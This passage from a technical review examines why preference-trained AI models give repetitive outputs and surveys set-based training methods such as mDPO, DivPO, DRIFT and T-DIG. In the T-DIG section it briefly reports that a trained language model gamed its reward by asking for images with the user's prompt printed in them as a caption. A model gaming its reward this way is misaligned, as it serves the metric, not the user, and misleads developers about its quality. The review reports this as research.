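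Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. About 80% of the responses compared time to a river, and 14% compared it to a weaver. The rest included comparisons to a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle. Many of the rarer comparisons came from a few models that gave several metaphors in one response. The repetition persists in newer models, although time was among the least varied of the 12 topics the researchers tried.

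Neither team has a good measure of how much people's answers to these prompts would vary. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that does so 80% of the time might be more repetitive than a group of human writers or just as repetitive. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

They also tried rewording the prompts, for example by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. The answers then varied more in meaning. Among answers that expressed a recognisable idea, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of different ideas did not clearly increase, and they didn't check whether the metaphors were good.

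These experiments show how similar finished models' answers are, but they can't distinguish the four causes because they don't compare each model with an earlier version. Models from different companies may also give similar answers because they learned from the same text or from each other's outputs.

### Scores for disputed and equally good answers

*Artificial Hivemind* also tested whether reward models agree with people about open-ended answers. It uses 25 human ratings or comparisons per item, enough to distinguish answers that everyone finds acceptable from answers that some people love and others dislike.

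The researchers compared the average ratings with scores from six leading reward models and from language models acting as judges. The scores matched the ratings less closely when people disagreed about an answer or when the answers were about equally good. The researchers conclude that reward models score equally good answers differently, and that training therefore favours one of them for no good reason.

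The drop in agreement is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because agreement tends to fall whenever the answers differ less in quality. If a reward model's errors are as large as the typical differences in quality among all the answers, its scores will have a correlation of 0.71 with true quality. Among answers whose quality varies half as much, the same errors would reduce the correlation to 0.45, although the model is no less accurate on them.

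Even if errors were the same size everywhere, they could do more harm where answers are equally good, because the optimiser magnifies even an accidental lead. Where one answer is clearly better, the same error might not change which one ranks first.

The repeated ratings let researchers measure disagreement between people, which most preference datasets don't allow. They don't show how much variety is lost by averaging over those people. Measuring that loss would require training models on different groups' judgements and comparing their combined outputs with those of a single model.

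### Agents that choose for people

People can also lose variety when they let an AI model choose among existing things for them. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, had GPT-4o make choices for 1,000 Facebook users. Each time, it picked between two pages the user already followed, either with a personal profile of the user or with no information about them. The researchers compared its roughly 42 usable choices per person with random picks from the same pairs, which on average preserve the mix of pages the user followed.

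In a second experiment, 348 people each picked 10 to 15 films, books and podcasts from lists of 150. Agents based on GPT-5-mini then picked the same number for them. Matz and colleagues measured how unpopular the chosen items were, which they call distinctiveness, and how widely each person's items spread across topics. As a second measure of variety, they used the personalities of each page's followers in the Facebook study and the differences between items in this experiment. The table shows how the agents' choices differed from the human baseline, in standard deviations.

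| | Agent without a profile | Agent with a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook pages: distinctiveness | −0.21 | −0.08 |
| Facebook pages: variety of topics | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| Facebook pages: second measure of variety | +0.12 | −0.09 |
| Films, books and podcasts: distinctiveness | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Films, books and podcasts: variety of topics | +0.29 | no clear difference |
| Films, books and podcasts: second measure of variety | +0.29 | −0.18 |

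The agents without profiles strongly favoured popular films, books and podcasts, but gave each person a slightly more varied collection than people chose for themselves. Agents with profiles made more distinctive choices, but each person's collection was less varied. An agent may reasonably infer that someone likes science fiction, then pick so much of it that the collection leaves out the comedies they would have included, even if each film suits them well.

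Matz and colleagues also compared agents that chose all the items at once with agents that chose them one at a time. Choosing one at a time led to more popular and less varied collections, just as it led the students choosing snacks to pick less varied ones.

This comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of ignoring the set as a whole, because the agents had the same options but differed in whether they chose the items together. However, it tests how a trained model selects items, not how annotators label outputs. The experiment also didn't test the model before preference training, so the agents' tendency to choose popular films could come from the pretraining text.

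### When less variety is better

Less varied outputs are often an improvement. A sum has only one right answer, and a model that stops making mistakes will usually become less varied. On a set of school maths problems, the Olmo base model was right 56% of the time and the finished Think model 93%.

Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety again among correct answers only. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all of it had come from wrong answers. On maths problems, 57–64% of the loss remained. On a test of following format instructions, such as a required length, 83% remained, although many different texts can satisfy such instructions equally well.

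Even for problems with a right answer, a varied set of attempts can be useful. The Think model solved 87.7% of the HumanEval problems on one try, compared with 81.2% for Instruct. With 16 tries, Instruct solved 98.2% and Think 95.7%. A programmer who can test all 16 attempts would do slightly better with Instruct, just as a user choosing from a menu of outputs can do better with a policy that is worse at producing a single output.

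Variety can matter even more when someone uses the whole set. Zhang and colleagues generated batches of 1,000 maths problems and trained small language models on each batch. The models' average accuracy was 32.8% before this training, 30.6% after training on problems requested one at a time, 34.3% with problems requested in lists, and 36.1% with verbalized sampling. Here the benefit of a varied set can be measured without asking for anyone's opinion, although the batches may also have differed in quality.

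For creative writing, it is harder to weigh the gain in quality against the loss of variety. Both finished Olmo models lost about 63% of the base model's variety on stories, yet an AI judge comparing single stories preferred theirs to the base model's more than 97% of the time. A finished model is probably the better choice for a reader who wants one story, but an anthology editor might not want ten stories from it.

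Annotators in Zhang and colleagues' study judged how different the poems or jokes in each pair were, but didn't say which pair they would rather have. Matz and colleagues' experiment gives better evidence of how much variety people wanted, at least for films, books and podcasts, because people built their own collections. The agents without profiles built more varied collections than people did on average, so a more varied set isn't always closer to what people would choose.

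People also differed in how much variety they chose, but with most of the personalised agents, someone who picked an unusually varied collection was generally no more likely to receive one. The agents that matched people's variety much better had seen their other choices of the same kind, such as films they had already picked, and did best when they chose the whole collection at once.

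## Training on comparisons between sets of outputs

If comparisons of single outputs don't capture people's preference for variety, developers could compare whole sets instead. Several teams have tried versions of this since 2024. Their methods differ in what they compare, but nearly all replace human judgements of sets with something cheaper.

The most direct method comes from Wang and colleagues, who also supplied the example of the software engineer. They start from the Bradley–Terry formula and put groups of outputs in the place of single ones:

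P(group G preferred to group H) = σ(r(G) − r(H)).

Here r(G) is a score for the whole group, and it doesn't have to be the sum of its items' scores. It could include a bonus for variety, which could make it higher for a mixed pair of images than for either matching pair.

The next step removes this possibility. As in DPO, Wang and colleagues write a group's score in terms of the policy's probabilities, as β × log(π(G)/π_ref(G)) plus a term that cancels. They assume that the policy generates each output independently, so the probability of a group is the product of its outputs' probabilities. They then take the geometric mean of those probabilities, so that larger groups don't get more extreme scores. The group's score becomes the average of its outputs' DPO scores, s(y) = β × log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

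They call the resulting method multi-sample DPO, or mDPO:

loss = −log σ(average s in the winning group − average s in the losing group).

With one output in each group, this is ordinary DPO. A second version, mIPO, extends Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between winners and losers. Write g for the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) in the winning group minus the average in the losing group. Then

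loss = (g − 1/(2τ))²,

where the developer chooses τ. At τ = 0.1, the target gap is 5. With small groups, random variation makes the squared term too large on average, so Wang and colleagues subtract an estimate of the excess. They have no such correction for mDPO, but its error shrinks as the groups get larger.

### Where the group labels came from

No person chose between groups in the training data for these experiments. The researchers usually decided in advance which kind of group would win.

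| Experiment | Winning groups | Losing groups |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | Numbers drawn evenly from the range | Numbers drawn unevenly |
| Portraits of people in various occupations | One image for each combination of three races and two genders | Images from the original model |
| Short stories | Stories by Llama 3-8B, prompted for five different genres | Stories by Llama 2-7B, with no genre given |
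| General instructions | Answers by Llama 3-70B | Answers by Llama 3-8B |

For random numbers, the rule is as good as a human label because the prompt asks for an even distribution. The original Llama 3-8B strongly favoured 7. After training on about 3,000 pairs of groups, the mDPO model spread its answers more evenly than the DPO model on 80% of the test prompts, and the mIPO model beat the IPO model on 95%. But DPO and IPO, which compare single outputs, also beat a supervised baseline on 98–99% of prompts, so most of the improvement didn't require groups.

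For the portraits, Wang and colleagues measured variety with Simpson's index, the chance that two images picked at random belong to different categories.

| | Original model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | mDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (maximum 0.50) | 0.110 | 0.318 | 0.283 | 0.353 |
| Race (maximum 0.67) | 0.124 | 0.454 | 0.447 | 0.516 |

A gender index of 0.110 would result from a 94–6 split in every occupation, and 0.353 from a 77–23 split. Supervised fine-tuning on the balanced images produced most of this change. DPO and mDPO both started from the fine-tuned model, and mDPO slightly increased variety while DPO slightly reduced it. Under the rule, the goal for every occupation is also an even split, although Richter and colleagues' participants mostly wanted something closer to the real proportions.

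In the story experiment, training on groups of five brought the genres closer to an even mix. KL divergence from an even mix was 0.170 with DPO and 0.142 with mDPO, and it was 0.125 with IPO and 0.050 with mIPO. GPT-4o also gave mDPO's stories a higher average score than DPO's, 11.5 out of 14 compared with 10.6. Some of this gain in quality may come from extra examples, because the preferred stories in the training data came from a newer model, and mDPO trained on five of them per prompt while DPO trained on one.

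The last experiment concerned quality rather than variety. Llama 3-70B usually writes better answers than Llama 3-8B, but not always, so some single-answer labels are wrong. Averaging quality over several answers reduces these errors. If the larger model wins 70% of single comparisons, and the quality of each answer is independent and normally distributed, the average of five of its answers beats the average of five from the smaller model about 88% of the time.

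Training on groups improved the results when the labels came from the models' names. When GPT-4o read the groups and chose the better one, groups had no advantage over single answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that comparing groups helps mainly when labels are noisy, and that comparing single answers works best when labels aren't noisy. This conclusion applies only to quality, since they didn't repeat the test for variety.

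### The same loss applied to two images

Because mDPO averages item scores, its group scores are additive, and additive scores can't rank the mixed pair {A,B} first. The calculation below applies the mDPO loss to that case. Wang and colleagues didn't train on this example, and the calculation omits a term that they add in some experiments.

Suppose people always choose {A,B} over {A,A}, and always choose {A,B} over {B,B}. The first comparison has weight w1 in the data, and the second has weight w2. The average score of {A,B} minus that of {A,A} is (s(B) − s(A))/2, and the difference for the other comparison is the reverse. So

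loss = −w1 × log σ((s(B) − s(A))/2) − w2 × log σ((s(A) − s(B))/2).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

s(A) − s(B) = −2 ln(w1/w2).

The result depends only on how often each comparison appears. If the two comparisons are equally common, the scores are equal and the trained policy keeps the reference policy's proportions. If the reference policy produces A 70% of the time, so does the trained policy, even though every label favours the mixed pair.

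Now suppose the losing pairs come from the reference policy's own draws. It produces {A,A} 49% of the time and {B,B} 9% of the time, so

s(A) − s(B) = −2 ln(0.49/0.09) = −3.39.

At β = 1, A's share falls from 70% to about 7%. Two images drawn from the trained policy would differ only 14% of the time, compared with 42% before training, even though everyone asked for mixed pairs.

The loss corrects for A appearing too often in the losing pairs, but the size of the correction is unrelated to the mix people want. At β = 4 the correction happens to produce an even split. Wang and colleagues used much smaller values for text (0.01 for the numbers and 0.1 for the stories), and either value would produce almost nothing but B in this example.

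Ordinary DPO could learn from the same data if it received one image drawn at random from each pair. The gap it learned would be half as large, and at β = 1 that gap would take A from 70% to 30%. In this example, the group comparison strengthens the correction but adds no information about how the images combine.

Two changes would help. Developers could draw new pairs from the policy as it trains, while keeping the original reference policy. As A becomes rarer, so do the {A,A} pairs that count against it, and at β = 1 A settles at about 54%. Developers could also add the term omitted from the calculation, which trains the policy to imitate the winning groups. In this example, every winning group contains one A and one B, so imitation alone would lead to an even split. Wang and colleagues included this term in the number experiment and, for IPO and mIPO, in the story experiment.

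Imitation can't explain all of the results. In the number experiment, the single-sample versions also had an imitation term and still did worse. In the story experiment, neither DPO nor mDPO had one. With five outputs per group, mDPO probably gets a steadier estimate of which outputs appear too often in the losing groups. This helps when the winning groups already have the right proportions, but someone has to know those proportions beforehand.

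### Accepted and rejected responses

Other methods with similar names don't compare sets in this sense. In *Multi-Preference Optimization*, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) describe their method as a contrast between sets, but they build the sets from judgements of single responses. They sort several responses to a prompt into accepted and rejected sets, using human labels or a reward model's scores. When they have numerical scores, they accept every response above the average for that prompt.

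They then imagine picking one response from the whole collection, with better responses more likely to be picked. Using the same item scores as DPO, the chance that the picked response is an accepted one is

P = (sum of exp(s) over accepted responses) / (sum of exp(s) over all responses).

Training raises this probability. With one accepted and one rejected response, the method again reduces to DPO. A weighted version gives more influence to responses whose scores are far from the average. Gupta and colleagues report an improvement of up to about 17.5% over the best competing method on AlpacaEval 2, which compares models' answers to general instructions.

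The method uses responses that DPO would discard, but it cannot learn how much variety people want. If a prompt produces four near-identical good answers and one unusual good answer, all five are accepted. Five near-identical good answers would also all be accepted, and no label records that the second set is more repetitive.

The formula doesn't give extra weight to balance among the accepted responses either, because it adds up their strengths, exp(s). Two accepted responses with strengths of 9 and 1 contribute as much as two with strengths of 5 each, so the policy can satisfy the objective by strongly favouring one accepted response.

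### Rare answers as winners

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep the DPO loss and change which responses become the winner and loser. For each prompt, their method, DivPO, works as follows:

1. The model generates many responses.
2. A reward model scores each one.
3. Responses near the top of the range of scores form a pool of possible winners, and those near the bottom form a pool of possible losers.
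4. The most unusual response in the first pool becomes the winner, and the most ordinary response in the second becomes the loser.

A threshold ρ sets the size of the pools. If the scores run from 0 to 10 and ρ is 30%, responses that score at least 7 can win and those that score 3 or less can lose. At ρ = 0, DivPO pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest, which is a common way to prepare data for DPO. The researchers tried identifying unusual responses by the model's own probabilities, the frequency of each word among the responses, and another language model's judgement.

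In one experiment, researchers prompted Llama 3.1-8B to give a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation. Before training, the model named more than 10% of the people Astrid. The researchers generated 10,000 descriptions with each model and divided the number of distinct answers by the number of correctly formatted ones.

| Model | Different answers, averaged over the three details | Correctly formatted |
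|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, before training | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.2% | 100% |
| DPO, on a fixed dataset | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| DivPO, on a fixed dataset | 45.0% | 98.7% |
| DPO, with new responses during training | 8.5% | 100% |
| DivPO, with new responses during training | 54.1% | 99.8% |

The DivPO rows use word frequency as the measure of rarity. Generating new responses during training made DPO less varied and DivPO more varied.

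The two-image example suggests why new responses help DivPO. Suppose A and B are equally good and the policy produces A 70% of the time. DivPO labels B the winner because it is rarer. On a fixed dataset, B would win every comparison, and the ideal DPO policy would produce only B. With new responses, A becomes the winner once it is rarer, so the policy should stay near an even split.

In a second experiment, the models listed five words that could appear in a story with a given title. With ρ at 30%, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more varied than DPO's, and their average reward was 6.4% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 different words, and "witness" appeared in 11 of the lists. The DivPO model used 58 different words with the same average reward.

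The trade-off was clearer when the original Llama model turned the lists into one-paragraph stories.

| Source of the word lists | Different words in 16 stories | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 766 | 0.161 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.164 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.163 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.160 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.153 |

Lanchantin and colleagues want all high-reward responses to be about equally likely. That suits the request for a random person, but readers may prefer some good stories to others, and may want ten stories to share a style. The developer sets this trade-off by choosing ρ. The experiments don't include anyone's opinion of which row is best.

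### Rewards that depend on the rest of the set

The methods so far learn scores for single outputs, even when the labels concern groups. Jinnai, Honda and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Diverse and High-Quality Texts by Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, write down an objective that includes the missing part:

value of a set = sum of people's preferences for its items + people's preference for its variety.

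They then replace the last term with an automatic measure of how similar the texts are. Their method selects from the model's outputs without training the model. For translation, for example, it generates 128 candidates and builds a set of four by repeatedly adding the one that most improves the total. They weight similarity by a number λ and tried values from 0.1 to 2. At the same average quality, the sets were more varied than those from competing methods. The best text in each set was also closer to a human-written reference than when the method ignored variety, which is useful when the set is offered as a menu.

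In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) use a similar bonus to train image generators. Their method, DRIFT, generates a group of images for each prompt and gives each image its usual reward-model score plus λ times a measure of how much it differs from the rest of its group. If a group has nine copies of A and one B, B gets a large bonus and each A gets a small one. The researchers cap the bonus because defective images can look very different from the others. They also add random noise to the prompts and train on a subset of each group that leaves out extreme scores.

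With Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the generator and PickScore as the reward model, DRIFT kept 76% of the original model's variety, while a standard reinforcement learning method kept 51%. DRIFT's images also had higher rewards. But DRIFT optimised this measure of variety, and on another measure it kept 57% and the standard method 47%.

Liu and colleagues' own formula implies that the bonus can change which policy is best, although they present a proof that it doesn't. The bonus for a complete run depends on how much the final image differs from its group, so two images with the same reward can receive different totals. The usual theorem about such bonuses requires them to cancel out by the end of a run, and this one doesn't. If the proof were right, always producing the highest-scoring image would still be best, and the bonus would only slow the loss of variety. In the two-image example, however,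 a large enough bonus would make a mixture better than either image alone, which is presumably what a developer who adds it wants.

DRIFT still draws each image separately, so it can't guarantee a mixed pair. *T-DIG* (Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues, 2026) can come closer because it writes the prompts for the whole set together. A language model expands the user's request into several more detailed prompts, and an image generator turns each one into a picture. Training changes only the language model.

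T-DIG also asks users what they want to vary. When participants saw pictures of people at a table with laptops and books, one asked for different laptops and camera angles, another for different activities, and a third for different ethnicities. A general measure of variety would not distinguish between these requests.

The reward for a set of K images starts with a variety score,

variety = (effective number of different images − 1)/(K − 1).

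Another model judges how similar the images are in the attribute the user named. Four images that share that attribute score 0, two each of two kinds score 1/3, and four that all differ score 1. With two images, this reward ranks the mixed pair {A,B} first, with a score of 1, while {A,A} and {B,B} score 0.

Khanuja and colleagues found that this score doesn't work by itself. The table shows what happened to one image generator as they added penalties.

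| Reward | Variety | Match with the user's prompt | Average words per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.333 | 0.865 | 18 |
| Variety only | 0.617 | 0.228 | 90 |
| Plus a penalty for not matching the prompt | 0.458 | 0.857 | 123 |
| Plus a penalty for long prompts | 0.475 | 0.845 | 34 |
| Plus a penalty for low human-preference scores | 0.454 | 0.849 | 29 |

When the reward measured only variety, the images stopped matching the user's prompt. After the researchers added the first two penalties, the language model began requesting images with the user's prompt printed in them as a caption, which raised the matching score. The last penalty uses HPSv3, a single-image reward model, and applies when an image scores below the generator's usual level. Single-image scores therefore set a minimum standard for each image, while a different formula scored the set.

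People compared T-DIG's sets with those from other methods, including ordinary generation. They rated T-DIG's set more varied in 64–96% of cases, depending on the generator and competing method. In 57–83% of comparisons with ordinary generation, T-DIG's set was both more varied and matched the prompt at least as well. Raters didn't say which set they would rather have. If a user names gender as the thing to vary in ten pictures of CEOs, the variety score is highest with five men and five women, even if the user wants a different proportion.

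The tool has a slider for variety, and the 58 people who tried it could keep adjusting their sets until they were satisfied. About half complained that the slider was poorly calibrated, with low settings too subtle and high ones too sensitive. Still, a record of the sets users accept could show how much variety they want, which a rating of how varied a set looks can't do.

### What human labels for sets would cost

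T-DIG's training involved scoring 64 sets at each of 800 steps, or 51,200 sets for one model. Three human ratings per set would come to about 154,000, while Khanuja and colleagues collected about 2,400 for their whole evaluation. Only automatic scores are practical for training at this scale, but human labels could still be used to decide what those scores should measure.

Each label for a set also takes longer. Suppose an annotator reads 240 words a minute and compares stories of 300 words. Two single stories take two and a half minutes to read, and two sets of five take twelve and a half, so the annotator produces a fifth as many labels in the same time. Pictures are much quicker to compare, so they are a more promising place to start.

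Judgements of sets seem to be somewhat noisy but usable. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025), five annotators decided which of two sets of sentences was more diverse. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If they chose each side about equally often, two annotators would have agreed about 73% of the time, the same as InstructGPT's contractors did on single outputs. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement on 300 pairs of single responses. These studies used different texts and questions, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

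Developers can improve reliability by averaging ratings from more people. In *A Universal Avoidance Method for Diverse Multi-branch Generation* (2026), five raters judged on a five-point scale how fundamentally different the stories in a set were. The reliability of a single rater was 0.49. The standard formula for the reliability of an average gives 0.83 for five raters, and reaching 0.90 would take ten, each of whom would have to read every story.

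The wording of the question can make the task easier but can also change what it measures. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025), annotators received one attribute, such as the background, counted the different examples of it in each set, and used the counts to judge which set was more diverse. By this measure, a set of nine men and one woman is as diverse as a set of five men and five women, because both contain two genders. *PopAlign* (2024), which introduced another method of training image generators on groups, asked raters which set was "more diverse and fair". A rater who thinks the more diverse set is less fair has no suitable answer.

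Language models could supply some of these labels more cheaply. In the study of sentence sets, GPT-4o agreed with a human annotator 80.6% of the time on average. But all of these questions are about how diverse the sets are, so the agreement figures don't show how consistently people would choose the set they want to receive, or whether a language model could predict that choice.

Estimating the bonus for variety may not require a huge dataset, because a developer could keep an ordinary reward model for single outputs and use set comparisons only for the bonus. In the two-image example, with bonus d, the log-odds of choosing {A,B} over {A,A} are s(B) − s(A) + d, and the log-odds of choosing {A,B} over {B,B} are s(A) − s(B) + d. The average of the two is d, because the item scores cancel.

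Suppose the items are equally good and people choose the mixed set in 300 of 400 comparisons. The estimated bonus is ln(300/100) = 1.10, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 1.3 if the answers are independent. A few hundred labels could therefore be enough to measure λ instead of guessing it, at least for one kind of output and one measure of variety.

Menus and bundles would need separate estimates, and an average would still hide differences between people.
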